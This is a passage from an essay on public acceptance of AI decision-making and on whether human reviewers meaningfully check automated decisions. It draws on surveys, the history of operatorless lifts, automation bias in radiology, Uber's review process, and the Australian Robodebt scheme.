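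Before giving these ratings, participants ticked whether each use was risky, created a benefit, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability. The researchers then tested how well these five qualities predicted a use's average acceptability. They fitted a formula to 99 of the 100 uses, predicted the rating of the one left out, and repeated this for every use. The five qualities explained 91.4% of the variance in average ratings across uses, while risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%.

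That gap of about 22 points is evidence against the results view as an account of what people think. If people cared only about good and bad effects, knowing whether they found a use dishonest or unnatural should have added little.

Someone who dislikes a use may tick every bad quality to match, so the 91.4% could merely reflect that dislike. To check, Eriksson and colleagues separated the participants who found a use acceptable from those who found it unacceptable, and gave the two groups' perceptions equal weight. In this strictest check, the qualities still explained 46.6% of the variance. People on opposite sides largely agreed about which uses were risky or reduced accountability, but much less about which were beneficial.

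For 40 uses by organisations, the fitted formula was

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64*R* + 1.05*B* − 2.27*D* − 2.62*U* − 0.99*A*,

where each letter is the share of participants who ticked risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness or reduced accountability. Applying it to two of the uses shows where the difference between them comes from.

| Quality | Sentencing | Benefits | Contribution to the predicted gap |
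|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 91% | 49% | 0.69 |
| Creates benefit | 20% | 51% | 0.33 |
| Dishonest | 39% | 21% | 0.41 |
| Unnatural | 50% | 20% | 0.79 |
| Reduces accountability | 62% | 60% | 0.02 |

The formula predicts a gap of 2.2 points, but the actual gap is 1.7. Unnaturalness contributes the most. This is awkward for all five views, because none of them treats unnaturalness as a reason. Perhaps people ticked "unnatural" when they felt that a person ought to be there but couldn't say why. The wording may also have affected the answers, because the sentencing question ruled out human review and the benefits question did not.

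Participants thought both of these two uses reduced accountability, so accountability hardly distinguishes them. It does help distinguish organisations' uses of AI from one another. A use that everyone thinks reduces accountability has a predicted rating about one point lower than a use that no one thinks reduces it. For personal uses, the difference is only 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

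The fourth view predicts this contrast. Someone who lets AI plan her diet answers only to herself, like the owner of a robot vacuum, but an agency that lets AI decide who receives a benefit owes someone else an explanation. With only 40 uses of each kind, the contrast could be partly chance, and it needs to be replicated outside the United States. Still, participants' ratings show the difference even though they were never told that accountability should matter more for organisations.

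### Machines as managers and judges

In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee had people read about decisions at work and told them that either a manager or an algorithm had made each one. For what she called mechanical tasks, such as drawing up a shift schedule, people found the manager and the algorithm equally fair. For human tasks, such as hiring and evaluating staff, they found the algorithm less fair and trusted it less. Some thought it lacked the intuition to judge people, and others found it dehumanising to have a machine evaluate them.

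The first of those reasons belongs to the judgment view and may weaken as machines improve, but the second belongs to the fourth view and may not. Job applicants in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) accepted that an AI interviewer might make them less nervous, but many rejected it as a replacement for a person. One said that "either you're speaking to a bot, or you're not". Participants also took the use of a bot as a sign that the employer didn't care enough to send someone.

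People seem more willing to let a machine check whether others have followed moral rules than to let it make moral decisions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 302 people in which the average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding. Among those asked about checking, 35% mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives. Among those asked about deciding, 52% thought that moral situations were too emotional, subjective or complex to leave to AI. These answers support the judgment view better than the table of occupations does, though the answer about ulterior motives is close to the republican argument that a machine has no will for anyone to fear.

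Judges are the most useful case because so much of the philosophical argument concerns them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), had Americans read about legal proceedings with either a human or an AI judge and rate their fairness. People rated the human proceedings as fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. They rated those AI proceedings about as fair as proceedings in which a human judge did neither.

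When Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked about fairness, the gap had more to do with whether participants thought the judge would decide accurately and consider the case thoroughly than with whether the judge would understand the litigant's point of view. That fits the results view. But when Friis and Riley asked Americans whether jobs should be off limits to machines, respondents put administrative law judges close to clergy. Both findings can be true, because people may think a procedure is reasonably fair and still not want a machine to run it.

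*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) describes a newer experiment that applies the same-result test almost directly. The registered plan is to ask about 1,500 US adults to choose between human decisions and an AI system, for either courts or weapons. In some versions, a person can override the AI. The first choice involves no stated difference in outcomes. The researchers then offer larger and larger improvements in performance, equal treatment or cost, up to 100%, and record who never switches. To test whether participants mean what they say, the experiment also lets them give up part of a bonus to change the size of a donation to a group that campaigns against such uses.

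The registration describes the study's design but does not report results. If most people who reject an AI judge with the same outcomes as a human judge accept one with outcomes 5% better, their objection is not a strong one. If a large group never switches, that would suggest their objection was not about performance. *Algorithmic Aversion?* already provides some evidence of the first pattern for weapons. It reports that Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons depend significantly on whether they think the weapons make more errors than human-operated ones.

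### How the lift lost its operator

Attitudes measured in 2025 may not last, and people who expect them to fade often point to the history of the lift. An operator used to control each car by hand, stop it level with the floor and open the doors. Mistakes could cause gruesome accidents. In an interview for *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015), the historian Lee Gray recalls that businessmen would leap into a departing lift, and one who tripped might end up lying half inside it before the operator could stop it.

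Inventors had been trying to do without trained lift operators since the 1880s. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes an 1891 design with a button for each floor, and another from a few years later meant for "unskilled persons", especially in private houses. Around 1900, passengers who found a lift without an operator would look inside, step back out and ask where the operator was. According to Henn, the public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with operatorless lifts.

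Waymo's *examples of automation that raised eyebrows before becoming mainstream* uses this history to reassure people about driverless cars, but fear only partly explains the delay. The 1891 lift ignored calls from other floors while anyone was inside, so it could carry only one passenger or party at a time. Otis, the largest manufacturer, had one of the first systems for coordinating automatic lifts only in 1925, according to a later part of Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. Even in 1950, Joshua Shirley, an Otis supervisor, thought lifts without operators were impractical in busy office buildings. His solution was to seat the operators at a console downstairs and let them watch each car on television, according to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*.

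In 1945 a strike by New York's lift operators kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs, and building owners demanded a change. Manufacturers ran advertisements showing children pressing the buttons and a grandmother riding safely. They also installed a recorded voice that told passengers what to do, a red stop button and an emergency telephone. The number of operators in the city fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 by 1963, according to a news report reproduced by Realtime1960s (1963). Some young women still refused to board until half a dozen people were inside, although the police had no figures showing that automatic lifts had led to more crime.

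Lift operators also objected to automatic lifts. In 1953, their union in Chicago told tenants that the new lifts wouldn't lower the rent and that an operator could prevent robberies and assaults (Pessimists Archive, *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators*, 1953). The union was right to fear for its members. The economist James Bessen later found that lift operator was the only one of 270 occupations in the 1950 US census that automation had eliminated (Newser, *Number of US Occupations Automated Since 1950*). Passengers eventually accepted automatic lifts, but their acceptance doesn't answer the complaint of the operators who lost their jobs.

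The lift is also a poor guide to whether people will accept automated judges. Passengers feared falling, getting stuck and being attacked, which better doors, telephones and cameras could address. There is little sign that they thought they were owed a human operator. Their objection resembles people's current objection to automated filing, which a better machine would remove. And people who cite the lift have chosen a technology that the public came to accept. Friis and Riley point instead to genetically modified crops and nuclear power, where public resistance held back potentially beneficial technologies, at least at first.

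### When the rejection comes before the reasons

Some of the reasons people give for rejecting AI may not be their real ones. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys in which few Americans opposed the AI uses they were asked about, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. Attitudes to different uses were also correlated, and a single general attitude explained them better than separate judgements of each use's risks and benefits. In a later grading task, participants with stronger moral objections used AI less, even when it would have benefited them. An increase of one standard deviation in the strength of moral objection was associated with a 42% fall in use.

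An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the moral attitude comes first and shapes people's later explanations. If so, someone who says they reject AI judges because the judges make mistakes will find another reason once the mistakes stop. This is a real possibility, and a reason not to take every explanation in a survey at face value.

The evidence doesn't establish that conclusion, though. Attitudes to several uses could correlate because people apply the same principle to all of them, for example that certain things should come from a person. A principled objector would also refuse to change their mind whatever the benefits. Most people wouldn't accept the sale of votes even if it made elections cheaper and governments better, and we don't conclude that they have no reason. The grading task shows that the attitude predicts later behaviour, but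 so do sincere principles.

In the introduction to a follow-up essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Victória Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), who worked on this research, accepts that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is. The answer depends on the argument for the objection, and past appeals to repugnance suggest that the feeling alone is weak support. *Harm Mediates the Disgust–Immorality Link* reports that the bioethicist Leon Kass appealed to the "wisdom of repugnance" against cloning, and that a psychologist tried to turn people against same-sex marriage by describing gay sex in a disgusting way. Many people who once felt that disgust now think it was no evidence of right or wrong.

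### Learning or getting used to it

If people come to accept machine judges, it may be because they have learned something, perhaps that the machines are fair or that human judges never gave defendants the attention people imagined. Or they may have stopped noticing a loss, as people who move next to a motorway stop hearing the traffic. Huq's prediction that our children will find automated decisions sensible and mundane could come true either way.

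Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of a particular use tended to find it more acceptable. The typical correlation was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for organisations' uses, where 1 would be a perfect match. At least for personal uses, some of this correlation must arise because people are more likely to try things they already approve of. Experienced users also saw more benefit and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness, and these perceptions accounted for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance. Seeing less risk could well be a sign of learning, but seeing less unnaturalness looks more like habituation, since many new things seem unnatural only until they are familiar.

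An experiment could show better than a survey whether people are learning how well the software works or just getting used to it. Researchers could have two groups of volunteers make practice claims for a benefit over several months. One group would use accurate software and the other would use software that makes three times as many mistakes, and both would see how their claims should have turned out. If the volunteers are learning, the first group should become more accepting and the second less accepting. If both become equally accepting, they are just getting used to the software.

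It would also help to ask people who have dealt with both officials and machines. A claimant who has only received automated letters may be content because she doesn't know what a good caseworker could have done for her. Her contentment would mean more if she had met one and still preferred the software. Another check is to tell people what changed their minds and see whether they can still justify their acceptance. A lift passenger who learns that advertisements showing grandmothers were meant to win her over can reply that the lifts are safe. Someone who accepts automated refusals because every bank uses them and complaining is pointless can't offer a similar justification.

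These tests work best for objections about performance. People can learn from experience that a machine's sentences are accurate, but they can't learn in the same way that an offender has no claim to a human judge. On that point, they would have to learn from arguments, or from offenders' accounts of what it was like to face a judge and to face a machine.

### Whose acceptance counts

Even a well-informed majority can't give permission on someone else's behalf. Suppose most citizens came to accept that software should decide asylum cases. Hardly any of them would ever apply for asylum, and if an applicant has a claim to a human decision, only she can give it up. A majority that rejects a machine may likewise be making others bear the consequences, as some residents of Flint may have done when they pressed for digging in every neighbourhood.

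Public attitudes still matter in practice. A court that most people regard as illegitimate will struggle to get them to obey it, and a government that ignores people's views on how it should treat them has a problem even if its software is excellent. These are reasons to persuade people before automating, or to wait, but they do not show that the automation would wrong anyone.

For some tasks, though, acceptance is more than evidence, because it changes what doing the task means. Many people send printed condolence cards with a stranger's verse, and the bereaved don't usually feel cheated, because everyone knows that the sender only chose and signed the card. Machine-written letters could become equally ordinary. A widow who received one would then correctly assume only that a friend had thought of her and asked for a suitable letter. The students at Vanderbilt could not have read their email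 that way in 2023, so their anger may have been justified even if a similar email would one day offend nobody.

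## Whether a human reviewer supplies what automation removes

Adding a human reviewer is the obvious remedy when it is wrong to leave people out of a decision, but a reviewer who approves whatever appears on her screen adds little except a signature. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists Canada, China, the European Union, the United States and the African Union among those that have endorsed a right to a human decision. Many governments have done so in ethics guidelines, which are easier to adopt than to put into practice.

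### Three rights with one name

The paper distinguishes three forms of the right. The first lets the person affected appeal a machine's decision to a human reviewer, who has the final say. The second lets her opt out beforehand, so that a human decides from the start. The third excludes machines from certain kinds of decision, whatever the people involved prefer.

| Right | What the person affected must do | Where it finds most support |
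|---|---|---|
| To contest | Suspect a mistake and complain | The results view, and the claim to an answer |
| To opt out | Ask before the decision | The claim to recognition, which she may also decline |
| To exclude machines | Nothing | The judgment view, and the case for juries |

Someone who cares only about results can support a right to contest, provided reviewers correct more mistakes than they make. The right also gives a refused applicant somebody who must answer her. It comes too late to give her recognition, which a right to opt out can provide.

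Excluding machines makes the most sense when the choice doesn't belong to the affected person alone, as with jury service or a criminal sentence that also matters to a victim. Germany's rule against fully automating discretionary decisions is an exclusion of this kind. Defenders of the stakes view can accept any of the three and ask for a stronger one as the stakes rise.

The 2025 position paper *AI's growing due process problem* also argues that AI "in its current form" should not make certain major decisions because it cannot guarantee due process. In American law, due process includes a right to understand the reasons for such decisions and to contest them openly. The argument would not apply to a system that gave its real reasons and allowed a fair challenge, so the exclusion might be temporary.

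Most of the practical problems involve the right to contest a decision, because using it demands the most effort from the person the decision has already gone against. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, told the British regulator that its draft guidance underestimated the time and resources people lose in fighting inaccurate decisions. Those who do complain depend on the reviewer being willing to disagree with a machine.

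### Why a reviewer may change nothing

Sargeant and colleagues reviewed the research and report that people often rely too much on a model's recommendations, accepting them even when they are wrong. They also found evidence that people accept a recommendation more readily when it comes with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation is correct. This suggests that explanations may not make reviewers more critical.

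*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) shows how large the effect can be. In the experiment, 27 radiologists graded breast scans on a standard scale of suspicion, and each scan came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

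| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. Wrong suggestions would probably be rarer in a hospital than in this laboratory test, where 30% were wrong, but that might also make radiologists less watchful.

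Reviewers can also overturn decisions that were right. Let *m* be the machine's error rate, *k* the share of its mistakes that a reviewer corrects and *f* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. The error rate after review is

*m*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *m*)*f*.

If software gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, a reviewer who corrects 40% of the mistakes fixes 20. If she also wrongly reverses just 2% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 19 new mistakes, so the total falls only from 50 to 49. More accurate software leaves her fewer mistakes to fix and more correct decisions to spoil. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers are most eager to require a human when the stakes are high, given the evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport.

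These figures improve if people appeal selectively. Applicants who know the software has confused them with somebody else are more likely to appeal, so a reviewer who sees only appeals will find more mistakes per hundred cases than one who sees every case. This is a reason to tell applicants what information about them the software used.

A more ordinary problem is that reviewers spend too little time on each case. A witness told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that people often rubber-stamp a machine's decision after three to five seconds. The witness called this "quasi-automation" and thought organisations did it to evade legal rules. At five seconds a case, one person can approve 720 decisions an hour, which leaves time to check that a form has a name on it but not to read a letter about somebody's disabled sister.

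A reviewer also needs the power to change the result, and some reviewers who formally have it are discouraged from using it. Suppose a bank lets an employee reverse the software's refusals but records her name whenever she does. Her manager will hear about it if a borrower she accepted defaults, but nobody will find out if she upholds a mistaken refusal. Even a conscientious employee will therefore learn that agreeing with the software is safer.

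### Somebody to blame

It is fair to blame a reviewer for approving a mistaken decision only if she had enough time and information to notice the mistake, and the authority to correct it. Having a named person approve the decision is therefore not enough to close the responsibility gap, though it can seem to be.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people who lack this control "moral crumple zones". She compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that automated processes designed to include a person can fail in ways that are often outside that person's control.

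Suppose a welfare agency's software hides the date on which a claimant reported a new job. An official approves a repayment demand, unaware that the date proves it wrong. The agency can truthfully tell the claimant that an official reviewed her case, and it can discipline that official, but the next one still won't see the date. The claimant would be better served by an official who had chosen what the software shows, or at least by one who could stop the demands until someone fixed it.

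### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Courts sometimes have to decide whether a human review was real. Drivers in Europe sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs over software that helped to manage, fine and dismiss them. Uber said that people had reviewed the decisions, and a lower court accepted this. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023, in one of three linked judgments, and treated the decisions as solely automated (Turner, 2023).

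Uber said that its software flagged possible fraud and that staff in Kraków then investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023), the court held that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court found no case in which the team had spoken to a driver after the first warning and used that conversation to decide whether to close the account permanently.

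The ruling means that a company relying on human review must be able to show what the reviewers did, though it doesn't prove that the staff in Kraków did nothing. This is a sensible rule because drivers can't find out for themselves what the reviewers did. It also fills a gap in the law. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that European law entitles people to human intervention but gives no guidance on how to judge its quality.

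One way to test reviewers is to plant mistakes among the real cases and count how many they catch. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. This is a better test than counting how often reviewers reverse the software, because a low rate could mean either that the reviewers are not paying attention or that the software is usually right.

The drivers did not get their explanations quickly after winning in court. The appeal court had ordered Uber to provide data behind the decisions to close their accounts, but in October 2023 a lower court found that Uber still had not given two drivers, from Britain and Portugal, enough information. By then Uber's penalties had reached €584,000, at €4,000 a day, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023).

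### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

The best-documented case of removing human checks is Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It began with pilots in 2015, went fully online in September 2016 and claimed debts based on averaged income until November 2019. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in 2023.

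Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only what an employer had paid someone over a year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme's software divided annual pay by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Where the average was higher, the software treated the difference as unreported income, and the department demanded money back unless the person could show otherwise.

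Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. The software averages her annual pay of $26,000 over 26 fortnights and treats her as earning $1,000 in each. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is $700 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200.

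| Each fortnight | In work (13 fortnights) | On benefits (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $2,000 | $0 |
| Pay according to the average | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $700 |
| Benefit due on her actual pay | $0 | $700 |
| Benefit due on the average | $300 | $300 |

She received what she was entitled to. But based on the average, she was overpaid $400 in each of 13 fortnights, so the software calculates a debt of $5,200. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to $5,720. The same average implies that she should have received $300 a fortnight while she was working, but nobody offers her that money because she made no claim for those months, so for someone like her the mistakes don't cancel out.

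The department had good reason to expect this. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

### What the officials used to do

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two sets of records was only a reason to investigate. Staff picked about 20,000 of the most promising files a year, according to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if questions remained, required the employer to supply more specific pay records. For the woman in the example, those records would have shown that her wages stopped before her benefits began.

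Under the online system, she had to supply the proof herself, sometimes for work she had done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Department staff left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to push people online. Some letters went to old addresses, and others asked people to confirm their annual pay without warning them that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

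AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying these debts. People described feeling like criminals. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

### Would an official have prevented it?

Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Whether a reviewer would have helped depends on what they would have been allowed to do.

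An official who divided $26,000 by 26 would have got $1,000, as the software did. Staff ran a version of the scheme by hand in 2015, and they also raised debts from averaged income when people didn't reply. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, their department's use of averaging rose dramatically. In 2017 the minister added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. Over the next three financial years, averaging still played a part in between 52% and 66% of debts.

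One of the officials, a compliance officer named Colleen Taylor, had the judgment a reviewer needs and did see the problem, but she had no authority to change the formula. She worried that the process couldn't gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. She raised this in early 2016 with her supervisor and then with more senior managers. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who, the royal commission found, failed to engage with her concerns.

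So the formula and the decision to stop investigating together caused the false debts. Removing the officials made the harm much larger, though, because the department no longer had to decide which cases were worth its staff's time. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, when it had previously reviewed that many files in a year. If a proper investigation takes two hours, 20,000 a week would occupy more than 1,000 full-time staff. One person spending five seconds on each could approve them all in 28 hours.

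The scheme also saved only about $406 million of the $4.8 billion the government had budgeted for, and it cost about $971 million. The government had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to deal with people the online system had confused.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended more than a human in the loop: a clear path to review, plain explanations of how automated systems work, publication of the rules behind them and a body with the power to audit them. Publishing the rules might have done the most good, because anybody who had worked for only half the year could have seen that dividing annual income by 26 would misstate their fortnightly earnings.

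### Before, after and above the decision

These recommendations resemble a proposal by the legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl to involve people before, after and above the loop, instead of relying on a general right to have somebody inside it. Adams-Prassl's *The Right to a Human Decision* examines the purposes people have given for such a right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it has "failed on all counts".

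In a welfare agency, some people would check that a formula is lawful and test it on old cases before it is used to make decisions. Others would hear complaints afterward and correct mistakes. Supervisors could suspend the whole system, and they would look for patterns across thousands of cases, because an official who reviews one file at a time may never notice that every file contains the same mistake.

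The evidence from the radiologists supports this argument's claim about accuracy. The claim about dignity is harder to accept, because a burglar who wants a judge to consider him before sending him to prison doesn't get that from an auditor who studies 10,000 sentences, however good the audit is.

Robodebt also shows that human checks before and after a decision, and outside oversight, can fail just as badly. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal to cabinet did not mention it. In March 2017 a tribunal held that averaging was not enough evidence for a debt, and the department neither appealed nor changed its practice. The royal commission concluded that "individual recourse to review could make no impression" on a failure of this size. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported in April 2017 that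 the system complied with the law.

Oversight from above works only if the overseers can find out what is going on. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while the proposal was being prepared, and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

One reply to Adams-Prassl is that poor enforcement of a right doesn't show that the right itself is bad. Many countries entitle poor defendants to a lawyer. If the state pays so little that lawyers first meet their clients five minutes before the trial, the right is failing, and the remedy is to pay for more of the lawyers' time rather than to abolish the right. Similarly, a bank could give its reviewers half an hour per case and stop punishing them for disagreeing with the software.

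This reply works where the reviewer lacks time or power. It is weaker where she has both and still follows the machine, as the experienced radiologists often did. It also leaves out a risk that doesn't arise with the right to a lawyer. European rules on solely automated decisions don't apply when a human is meaningfully involved, so an organisation has a reason to make a symbolic review look meaningful. The applicant may then be worse off than with no review.

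But much of this trouble arises only when a person reviews a machine's answer. A judge who never sees a computer's proposed sentence can't defer to it. The evidence about deference therefore weakens the case for the right to contest much more than the case for the rights to opt out and to exclude machines, as long as the person deciding really works without the machine.

### Decisions that are partly human

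That condition is becoming harder to meet. *The right to human decision* warns that the line between human and AI decisions is not always clear, and that hybrid decision-makers will blur it further. EPIC describes a cruder case, with "a human pressing a button" while the software makes every decision that matters.

Some mixtures are more subtle. Sargeant and colleagues examine software that passes a case to a person when it is unsure. In lending, let *p* be the predicted chance that an applicant will default. The software's uncertainty is

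*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0 when the software is certain and 1 when the chance is even. If a bank sets the limit at 0.8, the software counts as unsure whenever *p* lies between about 24% and 76%. The bank could then hide the prediction and let a loan officer decide alone, or show it to her with a yellow warning flag.

Hiding the prediction gives some applicants a purely human decision, but only because the software has too little data on people like them. Sargeant and colleagues warn that these applicants are more likely to come from groups that lenders have historically neglected. They may wait longer, and the result may depend on which officer they get. The officer also can't predict the future any better than the software can. The researchers therefore think the warning flag is legally safer in Britain, though they aren't sure it leads to better decisions.

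Under the bank's policy, a human decision is a fallback for difficult cases, while Susienka treats it as something owed to the applicant. The same half-hour of an officer's attention could make an applicant feel singled out or respected, depending on why she got it.

A language model can affect a human's decision before her review begins. Suppose an official hears an appeal against a benefit cut. She has plenty of time, full authority to reverse the cut and no automated recommendation to follow. But a model has condensed the claimant's 60 pages into one and left out the claimant's disabled sister. The official believes she has considered the whole case, though she could weigh only the facts in the summary. The agency could reduce this risk by giving her the claimant's own letter and asking her to read it before the summary.
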